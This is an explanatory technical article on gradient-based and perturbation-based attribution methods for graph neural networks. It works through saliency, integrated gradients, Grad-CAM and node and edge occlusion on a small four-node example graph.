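# Gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution for graph neural networks

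## What does a graph neural network compute, and what is attribution?

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input, which is a set of objects and the links between them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as the objects and bonds as the links. Other uses include citation networks, social networks and networks of interacting proteins. A trained GNN returns a number or a class label but no explanation. Attribution methods try to explain a single prediction by giving each part of the input a score for its contribution. A chemist who sees the label "toxic" on a molecule can then look up which atoms and bonds pushed the model towards that label.

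The best-known attribution methods date from 2013 to 2017, and most grew out of work on images. Images have a fixed shape or can be resized to one, and every image passes through the same network connections. Graphs vary in shape, and the network's connections vary with them, so applying these methods to graphs takes some care.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph has a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. For a graph with $n$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, $X$, holds the node features, with one row per node. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) tests its model on Cora, a citation network with 2,708 documents as nodes, 5,429 citation links as edges and 1,433 word features per document. Edges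 can also have features, such as the type of a bond or the distance between two atoms in a molecule.

Edges in a graph can be directed, like citations, or undirected, like chemical bonds. Implementations commonly process an undirected edge as two arcs, one in each direction, and *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) does the same for attribution. A method that scores edges therefore gives each bond two scores.

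A graph of four nodes will serve as the running example. The target node $v$ has three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which have no other edges. Each node has a single feature: 0 for $v$, 3 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and −2 for $c$. With the nodes in the order $v, a, b, c$, the two matrices are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&1\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\\1\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

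A GNN keeps a vector $h_v$ for every node, starts it at the node's features, and updates it layer by layer. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme, message passing. Layer $\ell$ computes

$$m_v^{(\ell)}=\sum_{u\in N(v)} M\big(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\,h_u^{(\ell-1)},\,e_{uv}\big),\qquad h_v^{(\ell)}=U\big(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\,m_v^{(\ell)}\big).$$

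Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ holds the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The function $M$ turns each neighbour's vector into a message, the sum aggregates the messages, and $U$ combines the total with the node's old vector. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general form, in which another aggregation, such as a mean, can replace the sum. Training fixes $M$ and $U$. Since every node uses the same two functions, one trained network can run on graphs of any size.

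### Three ways to weight a message

Common GNN layers differ mainly in how much weight each message gets. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds the messages up with equal weight:

$$h_v^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(\ell-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(\ell-1)}\Big).$$

The MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number that adjusts the weight of the node's own vector. A sum loses less information than a mean, since two identical neighbours and four identical neighbours have the same mean but different sums. Xu and colleagues proved that no message-passing network of this kind can tell apart more graphs than the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a classical procedure that repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels. They also proved that a GIN with enough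 layers can match the test. The layer is still in use, and *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026) builds on the same update.

Setting $\epsilon$ to 0 and replacing the MLP with multiplication by 1 gives the sum model of the running example. Its output at $v$ is $0+3+1-2=2$.

Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) divides each message by a quantity that depends on degrees, the numbers of edges at the two nodes involved. It first adds a self-loop, an edge from each node to itself, so that a node's own vector travels as a message like the rest. Then

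$$h_v^{(\ell)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v\,d_u}}\;W^{(\ell)}h_u^{(\ell-1)}\Big),$$

where $d_v$ and $d_u$ count the self-loops, $W^{(\ell)}$ is a weight matrix fixed in training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Xu and colleagues write the GCN more simply, with a plain mean over the node and its neighbours. The mean model of the running example takes that simpler form with weight 1 and no nonlinearity, and its output is $(0+3+1-2)/4=0.5$. The exact GCN weights would give a slightly different number: $v$ has degree 4 and each neighbour has degree 2, so every neighbour's message gets weight $1/\sqrt{8}$ and the output is about 0.71. The two versions share the property that matters for attribution, which is that the weight on $b$'s message depends on how many other edges $v$ has.

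In the graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, the weights depend on the features as well. A small trained function computes a raw score $s_{vu}$ from the vectors of $v$ and $u$, and a softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{vu}=\frac{\exp(s_{vu})}{\sum_{k\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\exp(s_{vk})},\qquad h_v^{(\ell)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\alpha_{vu}\,W^{(\ell)}h_u^{(\ell-1)}\Big).$$

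If all four raw scores in the running example are equal, every weight is 0.25 and the layer reduces to the mean model. Because the weights sum to 1, one node's weight can't change without changing at least one other. For example, raising the raw score of $a$ from 0 to 1 while the others stay at 0 increases $a$'s weight to about 0.48, lowers each of the other weights to about 0.17, and moves the output from 0.5 to 1.25.

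### From node vectors to a prediction

The step after the last layer depends on the task. In node classification, such as assigning a topic to each document in Cora, the network predicts a node's label from that node's final vector. In graph classification, such as deciding whether a molecule is toxic, a readout first pools all the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the readout must return the same result whatever order the nodes come in, and a sum meets this requirement. Xu and colleagues sum the node vectors at each layer and concatenate the sums, while the 2026 clustering paper sums only the final layer's vectors.

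The running example is a node-level task whose output is the value at $v$. Adding a sum readout to the sum model would instead make the output the total of all four nodes' new values, $2+3+1-2=4$. The feature of $a$ enters that total twice, once through $a$ itself and once through $v$. A score for $a$ therefore depends on the chosen output as well as on the graph.

Each layer moves information one step along the edges. After $L$ layers, a node's output can depend on nodes up to $L$ steps away, and this $L$-hop neighbourhood is the node's receptive field. A two-layer GCN on Cora classifies a document from that document, the documents linked to it by a citation, and the documents linked to those. Features of nodes further away cannot affect the output, so their attribution scores should be zero. In a GCN, an edge just outside the receptive field can still affect the output, because it counts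 towards the degree of a node on the boundary. With a readout over the whole graph, the output can depend on every node.

### Attribution for inputs of fixed shape

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution for a function $F$ and an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. $F$ is one output of the network, such as its score for the class "dog". An attribution is a list of $n$ numbers in which the $i$-th number is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to a baseline input $x'$. The baseline represents absence, and for images it is usually a black picture. They justify using a baseline by arguing that people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause.

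The simplest method is saliency, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear model, the size of a coefficient shows how strongly the output responds to that input. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given input a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the partial derivatives. Saliency takes their absolute values:

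$$\text{saliency}_i=\left|\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

One backward pass through the network yields the scores for all inputs. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that maps of these scores tend to be noisy at the pixel level. Taking the absolute value also hides whether an input counted for or against the class.

Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies by the value of the input, $x_i\cdot\partial F(x)/\partial x_i$. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

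$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt,\qquad \sum_i \text{IG}_i=F(x)-F(x').$$

The equation on the right is completeness, which means the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline output is close to zero, in which case the scores divide up the whole prediction. The integral has to be approximated, which takes about 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

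Occlusion uses no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. With the square over a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball in the same picture stayed visible the top label became "tennis ball". For a single input the score is

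$$\text{occlusion}_i=F(x)-F(x\text{ with }x_i\text{ replaced by its baseline value}).$$

This is easy to interpret but slow, since the network must run once for each input feature. The result also depends on how much of the input is removed at once. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) varied the size of the grey patch, and only the larger patches highlighted the main subject of the picture.

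Ancona and colleagues also give an example that shows how saliency differs from the other methods. Two investments $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce a capital of $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$ after ten years, and someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra dollar would add more in the second investment. But the first contributes more to the final 115,000 dollars, 105,000 compared with 10,000. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all return these contributions when the baseline is zero, and Ancona and colleagues prove that the three always agree on a linear model.

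These methods can give different scores on nonlinear functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so saliency and gradient times input both give the only input a score of 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 2, including the rising half, which gives 0.5, and multiplies by 2 to get 1. Occlusion scores can add up to more than the output, as another of their functions shows. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ is 1. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to 0, so each input scores 1 and the scores add up to 2.

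| Method | Investments | Flat function at $x=2$ | $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.05 and 10 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 and 10,000 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 105,000 and 10,000 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 105,000 and 10,000 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

### What a graph changes

*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) defines an attribution on a graph as a weight for every node and every edge, so the number of weights varies from graph to graph. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) notes that graphs, unlike images, cannot be resized to a common number of nodes and edges, which rules out methods that train a generator to produce image masks. Derivatives and occlusion can still be used because they work on whatever inputs are present.

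Nodes also have no fixed order. Swapping the rows and columns of $a$ and $b$ in the matrices above gives the same graph and the same output at $v$. Unlike a pixel's position in a photograph, a row's position in $X$ doesn't correspond to a particular location, so averaging scores by position over many graphs makes no sense.

Attribution is harder for edges than for pixels. A pixel can be at half brightness, but a molecule either has a given bond or lacks it. A GNN layer can usually accept an entry of 0.5 in $A$, and some graphs have weighted edges. But if the network was trained only on zeros and ones, the derivative with respect to an edge describes its behaviour between the inputs it was trained on. Integrated gradients would follow a path of these intermediate graphs. It also needs a baseline graph to start from, which is a less obvious choice than a black image.

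An edge is also part of the computation. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) stress in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* that the input graph defines the network's own connections. Blacking out a pixel changes an input value passed through fixed connections, whereas deleting the edge between $a$ and $v$ removes a connection. In the mean model, the deletion can also change the weights on the remaining messages, so "removing an edge" can mean more than one thing. A method can't avoid edges by scoring only node features, because in some datasets the nodes have no informative features and the label depends on the structure alone. Yuan and colleagues remark that studying single nodes may be meaningless in that case.

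Finally, every layer uses the same edges. Suppose we add a second, identical layer to the sum model. After one layer the values at $v$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 2, 3, 1 and −2, and after two the value at $v$ is $2+3+1-2=4$. The arc from $a$ to $v$ carries the value 3 in both layers. He and colleagues draw a computation graph with a separate copy of each arc for each layer, so that a method can score each copy separately or the original edge as a whole.

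Reuse affects node scores too. Schnake and colleagues warn that an attribution to the input features may reflect only a node's importance in the first layer. In the two-layer sum model, gradient times input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline and occlusion all give the feature of $v$ a score of 0 because its value is 0. Yet half of the final value of 4 comes from what $v$ collected from its neighbours in the first layer and carried into the second.

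## How are gradient scores for node features carried over to graphs?

The node feature matrix $X$ is an array of numbers, so a gradient method designed for pixels can run on it almost unchanged. With the graph held fixed, backpropagation computes the derivative $\partial F/\partial X_{ui}$ for every feature $i$ of every node $u$. These derivatives form a matrix of the same shape as $X$, with one row per node.

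In the sum model of the running example, the output at $v$ is $x_v+x_a+x_b+x_c$, so every derivative is 1. The mean model divides the same total by 4, so every derivative is 0.25.

| Node | Feature | Gradient, sum model | Gradient, mean model | Gradient times input, sum model | Gradient times input, mean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
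| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| $c$ | −2 | 1 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

Saliency gives $a$ and $c$ the same score, although $a$ adds 3 to the sum model's output and $c$ subtracts 2. Gradient times input gives them different scores, and its scores add up to the outputs of 2 and 0.5. But under this method a feature with the value 0 always scores 0, even when 0 stands for a meaningful state such as "healthy". Coding the two states as −1 and +1 avoids this.

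Papers also treat the sign of the gradient differently. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) takes the squared norm of each gradient and calls the method sensitivity analysis. *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) sets negative derivatives to zero before taking the norm. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses absolute values and averages them over a node's features. None of these choices breaks the tie in the example, because the derivative at $c$ is positive. Raising $c$'s feature would raise the output, even though its current value lowers it.

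Baldassarre and Azizpour show the practical effect with a simulated disease. Each node is a person who is sick or healthy and may be immune. A sick person infects a neighbour unless the neighbour is immune or the edge is marked "virtual". A one-layer network predicts everyone's state after one step of the spread. For a healthy person who caught the disease from a neighbour, sensitivity analysis gave a high score to that person's own starting state. The derivative is correct, since someone who starts out sicker ends up sicker, but it describes what would change the prediction. A person asking for an explanation usually wants to know where the infection came from.

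### Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass to keep only the features that increase the output. An ordinary ReLU passes a derivative back only if its input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the derivative arriving from the layer above to be positive, and otherwise replaces it with 0.

Guided backpropagation can also remove features that raise the output. Suppose a network computes $-\max(0,\,3-x_b)$, where $x_b$ is the feature of node $b$ and equals 1. The output is −2 and its derivative with respect to $x_b$ is +1, so raising $x_b$ would raise the output. But the derivative that reaches the ReLU in the backward pass is −1, so guided backpropagation sets it to 0 and $b$ gets a score of 0. Pope and colleagues' method would keep the score of 1 because it clips only the final gradient.

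In the infection task, guided backpropagation correctly identified the sick neighbour as the source of an infection. For an immune person who stayed healthy, however, it highlighted a sick neighbour, while the plain gradient correctly identified immunity as the reason, with a negative value on the "immune" feature. Baldassarre and Azizpour found the gradient's sign informative enough to plot the unsquared gradients in their detailed results.

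SmoothGrad addresses a different problem, noisy gradients, by repeatedly adding random noise to the input and averaging the resulting scores. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues applied it to graphs by adding Gaussian noise to the node and edge features, with $\sigma=0.15$ and 100 samples, and averaging gradient times input. They chose the settings whose scores best matched the known answers on one of their own test tasks, recognising benzene rings, so a user without known answers can't choose settings this way.

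In the running example, SmoothGrad changes nothing on average because a linear model has the same derivatives everywhere. It can help near a bend in a nonlinear function, where a small change in input can abruptly change the derivative. The molecular features in this test record each atom's type as a 1 in one column and 0 in the others, so a noisy atom might be 0.9 carbon and 0.1 nitrogen, which is hard to interpret chemically. The noise doesn't change the edges, so SmoothGrad averages over variations in features but not in graph structure.

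### CAM and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) scores the node vectors in the last layer instead of the input features. Pope and colleagues argue that features at this depth tend to be more meaningful, as with faces compared with edges in an image network. Their network has three GCN layers, a mean readout and a linear classifier. Write $F_{n,k}$ for entry $k$ of node $n$'s last-layer vector, $N$ for the number of nodes, and $w^c_k$ for the classifier's weight on entry $k$ for class $c$. The class score before the softmax is

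$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N F_{n,k}\Big)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Big(\sum_k w^c_k\,F_{n,k}\Big).$$

Swapping the two sums splits the class score into one term per node, and the bracket on the right is the node's CAM score. These scores average to $y^c$, or add up to it if the readout is a sum. Pope and colleagues then apply a ReLU, which sets the scores of nodes that lower the class score to zero, so the equality no longer holds.

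The derivation needs a linear classifier directly after the readout. Grad-CAM lifts the restriction by replacing the weights with gradients:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{n,k}},\qquad \text{score}_n=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k\,F_{n,k}\Big).$$

Grad-CAM works at any layer and with any differentiable classifier. In Pope and colleagues' network, each derivative is $w^c_k/N$, so $\alpha^c_k$ is also $w^c_k/N$. By these formulas, the last-layer Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by $N$, although they describe the two as equivalent. Dividing by $N$ doesn't change the ranking of nodes within a graph, but it does change how raw scores compare between a small molecule and a large one.

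Other papers use the name Grad-CAM for a formula without the averaging step:

$$\text{score}_n=\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{n,k}}\,F_{n,k}.$$

This is gradient times input applied to a hidden layer. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use it for the last layer and also average it over all layers. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) adds a ReLU but still weights each node by its own gradient. *DS-GCNs* (2020), which classifies brain networks for signs of Alzheimer's disease, also weights each node by its own gradient.

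Apart from the ReLU, the two formulas agree whenever the gradient is the same at every node. This is true in the last layer before a sum or mean readout, whatever classifier follows. The formulas can differ in earlier layers, with a max readout, and in node classification. For example, the final values at $v$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the two-layer sum model are 4, 5, 3 and 0. If the output is the value at $v$, the gradient is 1 at $v$ and 0 elsewhere. The node-by-node formula gives 4, 0, 0 and 0, which is correct but only restates that the output is read from $v$. The averaged formula uses $\alpha=1/4$ and gives 1, 1.25, 0.75 and 0. Node $a$ gets the highest score, although its final value has no effect on the output. One layer earlier, all four derivatives are 1, and before any ReLU both formulas give the useful scores 2, 3, 1 and −2.

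### A last-layer score describes a neighbourhood

Even a correct last-layer score can't be attributed to a single input node, because by the last layer each node's vector mixes information from its neighborhood. The one-layer sum model with a sum readout, whose output is 4, is a small example of this.

| Node | Input feature | Gradient times input | CAM before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
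| $a$ | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| $b$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $c$ | −2 | −4 | −2 |

Both columns of scores add up to 4. CAM gives $v$ a score of 2, although its own feature is 0, because $v$ receives 2 from its neighbours. Gradient times input assigns that amount to the neighbours' features instead, so $a$, whose feature enters the total twice, scores 6.

Each additional layer mixes information from more distant nodes into a node's features. In Pope and colleagues' three-layer network, the receptive field of a carbon in a benzene ring covers the whole ring and parts of the groups attached to it. An atom with a high CAM score is therefore the centre of a region that mattered, but the part responsible may be at the region's edge. Pope and colleagues also tried averaging Grad-CAM over all layers, which combines scores for regions of different sizes.

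Some networks merge nodes as well as combining their vectors. *Hierarchical Pooling and Explainability in Graph Neural Networks for Tumor and Tissue-of-Origin* (2026) applies saliency to a graph of genes after pooling layers have clustered the genes into "supernodes". A supernode's score reflects the combined, nonlinear effect of its genes, so it can't be used to rank them individually.

### How aggregation and graph size change the gradient

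With a mean readout, the gradient at each final node vector contains the factor $1/N$, so doubling the number of nodes halves the gradient, other things being equal. This correctly reflects that one node has less influence on the mean of a larger group, but it makes raw gradients hard to compare between graphs. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (Jaume, Pati and colleagues, 2020) studied breast-tissue graphs whose nodes are cell nuclei, with an average of 1,468 nuclei per graph. With the same classifier weights, a nucleus in a graph of that size would get a gradient about 70 times smaller than an atom in a molecule of 20 atoms.

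Averaging inside a layer similarly shrinks gradients around nodes with many neighbours. The derivative in the mean model is 0.25 because $v$ has three neighbours, and with 99 it would be 0.01. A sum avoids this shrinkage, but the choice between a sum and a mean usually depends on the task. Longa and colleagues needed a sum readout for a dataset where the class depends on the number of star-shaped parts in a graph, because none of their networks with a mean readout reached 95% training accuracy.

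Taking a maximum passes the gradient only to the largest input. If $v$ took the maximum of the four features instead of their sum, the output would be 3, with a derivative of 1 at $a$ and 0 at the other nodes. Node $b$ would score 0 even though it would supply the maximum if $a$ were absent. When node vectors have many entries, the maximum for each entry can come from a different node, which spreads the gradient somewhat.

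In Baldassarre and Azizpour's infection task, every method they tried on a healthy person with two sick neighbours identified only one of the neighbours when the network aggregated with a max, and both when it used a sum. But for an immune person surrounded by sick neighbours, many small contributions added up to a wrong prediction in the sum network, while the max network predicted correctly. They suggest keeping the max and changing the backward pass, so that it shares the score among all inputs that would have led to a similar prediction if chosen as the maximum.

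### Why distant nodes get small gradients

Even inside the receptive field, a node several steps away often gets a small gradient. Consider a long chain of nodes on which each layer adds a node's value to those of its two neighbours. After three layers, the derivative of a node's output is 7 for its own input, 6 for each neighbour's, 3 for each node two steps away and 1 for each node three steps away. These numbers count the routes by which a value can reach the output, including routes that stay at a node for a layer. If each layer takes a mean instead, every derivative is divided by 27, so each of the two most distant nodes still has 1/27 of the total sensitivity.

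Research on long-range communication in GNNs calls the same derivatives Jacobian sensitivity. In over-squashing, this sensitivity falls rapidly with distance because information from a fast-growing neighbourhood has to fit into a fixed-size vector. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) explains that bottlenecks make it worse, since all messages between two regions joined by only a few paths must share those paths. According to *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025), both the absolute sensitivity and a node's share of the total fall exponentially with depth on tree-like graphs. Rescaling the scores within a graph therefore doesn't correct the low scores of distant nodes.

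The graph's structure is only partly responsible for the fading of sensitivity. *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) uses a bound on sensitivity that combines a term for the graph's structure with a term for the model. *Position* (2026) notes that networks much deeper than the task requires also suffer from vanishing gradients. Some architectures counteract the fading. *Message-Passing State-Space Models* (2025) proves for its own design that an overall measure of sensitivity stays above zero at any depth on a connected graph.

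A low gradient score on a distant atom often correctly indicates that the network barely responds to that atom, but it is not evidence that the atom is chemically irrelevant. The gradient can also understate how much the network depends on the atom where the output has levelled off. Kakkad and colleagues raise this objection to both sensitivity analysis and guided backpropagation.

### When the node features are all the same

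When a dataset has no node features, a common workaround is to give every node the same constant. If that constant is 1, gradient times input equals the gradient. In the sum model, each score then counts the routes from a node to the output, which reflects the node's position but gives little information about which connections formed a decisive pattern. The problem is worse in the mean model, where the output doesn't depend on the structure at all because the average of ones is always 1.

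Hidden layers hold more information. After one layer of the sum model with constant features, $v$ has the value 4 and its neighbours have 2, so the vectors reflect the number of edges at each node. This may be why Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for data that consist only of connections. Edge features have the same limitation as node features. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that if edge features are missing or identical, no gradient flows back to the connections, even though the presence of a connection is information. They propose collecting scores at each message-passing step, while later methods take gradients with respect to the edges.

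### Choosing a cut-off

Users often want a set of important nodes, which requires a cut-off on the scores. Pope and colleagues scaled each graph's scores to add up to 1 across all nodes and both classes, and counted a node as highlighted if its score exceeded 0.01. If the scores were spread evenly, this cut-off would highlight every atom in a molecule of 20 atoms, where each score would be 0.025, but none in a molecule of 100, where each would be 0.005.

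This affects how to read their results, which come from two tasks with graphs of objects in photographs and three with molecules. Gradient saliency had the best fidelity overall, meaning that accuracy fell the most when they occluded the nodes it highlighted. On molecules that activate the estrogen receptor, the drop was 0.53, compared with 0.11 for CAM. But saliency highlighted more than 99% of the atoms on all three molecular datasets, and occluding almost a whole molecule is likely to damage a prediction however good the scores are.

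Saliency also highlighted nearly the same nodes for both classes, while CAM's two maps shared almost none. Pope and colleagues conclude that saliency is unsuitable for explaining a particular class. The cut-off partly explains the contrast, because two maps that each cover the whole molecule can hardly differ. CAM's formula probably contributes too, because training pushes the weights of two competing classes in opposite directions, so few nodes have a positive score for both after the ReLU.

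Jaume and colleagues also reject using a fixed number of important nodes, because their graphs vary so much in size. They repeated their analysis with the top 5, 10 and so on up to 50 nuclei and combined the results. This makes the results depend less on any one cutoff, but 50 nuclei are only about 3% of an average graph and a much larger share of a small one.

Longa and colleagues rescale the scores in each graph to run from 0 to 1 and average their fidelity measure over 99 cut-offs. Rescaling always gives the top node a 1, even if the original scores were almost equal, so they discard any explanation whose highest and lowest original scores differ by less than 0.001. They would discard the saliency explanation for the four-node example, since all four nodes have the same score.

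## What does it mean to remove a node or an edge?

Occlusion carries over from images to graphs by treating a whole node or edge as the part to remove. For a graph $G$ and a part $p$, the score is

$$\text{occlusion}_p=F(G)-F(G\text{ without }p).$$

The formula doesn't define "without", and explanation methods implement it in several ways. The choice of implementation can change the size of a score and sometimes its sign.

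### Removing a node

The most literal way to remove a node is to delete it together with its edges. Other methods keep the node and its edges but set its features to zero or to their average over all nodes in the graph. In the four-node example, that average is $(0+3+1-2)/4=0.5$.

| Node | Sum model: deleted | Sum model: zeroed | Sum model: averaged | Mean model: deleted | Mean model: zeroed | Mean model: averaged |
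|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | – | 0 | −0.5 | – | 0 | −0.125 |
| $a$ | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| $c$ | −2 | −2 | −2.5 | −0.833 | −0.5 | −0.625 |

Node $v$ has no deletion score because deleting $v$ would delete the output too.

In the sum model, deleting a neighbour or zeroing its feature removes its value from the total. In the mean model, deletion also leaves fewer values to average. Deleting $a$ changes the output from 0.5 to $(0+1-2)/3=-0.333$, so $a$ scores 0.833. Zeroing its feature gives $(0+0+1-2)/4=-0.25$ and a score of 0.75. A neighbour with feature $x$ in an average $m$ of $n$ values has a deletion score of $(x-m)/(n-1)$, which depends on how far its value is from the average and is 0 when the two are equal. Nodes $a$ and $c$ get deletion scores of equal size because their features, 3 and −2, are both 2.5 away from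 the average of 0.5.

In the mean model, replacing a node's feature with the average makes almost the same comparison as deleting the node, and the scores are three quarters of the deletion scores. In both models the replacement scores add up to 0, because a graph in which every node had the average feature would produce the same output. The scores show which nodes raise or lower the output compared with that uniform graph, but they don't divide the output among the nodes.

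Deleting a node also breaks any route that passes through it. Suppose a path runs from $u$ to $w$ to $v$, and a two-layer network without self-loops replaces each node's value, at every layer, with the sum of the values on its incoming edges. If $u$ has the feature 1, that value reaches $w$ after the first layer and $v$ after the second, so the output at $v$ is 1. The feature of $w$ reaches $v$ after the first layer, but the second layer overwrites it. Zeroing the feature of $w$ therefore gives a score of 0, while deleting $w$ gives a score of 1.

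In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) remove nodes in two ways. Their method, SubgraphX, searches for the most important connected part of a graph by deleting nodes with their edges, keeping only the largest piece if the graph splits. To score a candidate part, it instead sets the features of excluded nodes to zero and leaves the graph's structure unchanged, because the researchers argue that changing the structure can disturb the neural network too much.

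*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) instead disconnects the node from the graph, because this removes its effect on the target completely. But if a method keeps a node three steps from the target and removes the nodes in between, the distant node can no longer affect the output. To measure its indirect influence, *GraphSVX* selects one shortest path connecting it to the target.

In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) replace a removed node's features with the graph's average. They do this rather than cut out a subgraph because networks trained on particular structures, such as whole molecules, perform poorly on isolated pieces. In *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2025) mention another option, which is to permute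 a feature's values among the nodes so that every value is one that some node really had. But permuting the values in the four-node example changes neither output, since all four nodes have equal weight, so the test would miss features that clearly matter.

### Removing an edge

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove an edge. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the set of edges, such as degrees and attention weights. Message suppression sets the message on the edge to zero but leaves the degrees and attention weights unchanged.

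| Removed edge | Sum model, either removal | Mean model, message suppression | Mean model, structural deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ to $v$ | 3 | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| $b$ to $v$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| $c$ to $v$ | −2 | −0.5 | −0.833 |
| Sum of the three scores | 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Output change if all three go at once | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the mean model, message suppression keeps the divisor at 4, and the scores add up to the full output change of 0.5. Structural deletion reduces the divisor to 3, which gives the remaining messages more weight. Each deleted edge's score includes the effect of this reweighting, and the three scores add up to only 0.167. Deleting a neighbour gives the same score as deleting its edge because each neighbour has only one edge.

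With attention, the two removals can give the same edge scores of opposite sign. In the earlier case, $a$ has a raw attention score of 1, the other nodes have 0, and the output is 1.25. The message from $b$ has a value of 1 and a weight of 0.17, so suppressing it lowers the output by 0.17 and the edge scores 0.17. Under structural deletion, the softmax redistributes $b$'s weight among the other nodes. The weight of $a$ increases from 0.48 to 0.58, the output increases to about 1.30, and the edge scores −0.05. The output increases because $b$'s value, though positive, is below the weighted average.

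Some methods use edge occlusion under another name. In *EiG-Search*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) divide the change in output by the size of the change in the adjacency matrix and call the result a linear gradient. He and colleagues point out that for a single edge in an unweighted graph the divisor is 1, so the score equals occlusion for any GNN. Unlike an ordinary gradient, a linear gradient doesn't vanish where the output has levelled off, because it compares two outputs and involves no derivative. Lu and colleagues' timings suggest that occlusion is fast enough to use on small graphs. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, scoring all the edges and then searching for the best subgraph took 0.14 seconds per molecule on average.

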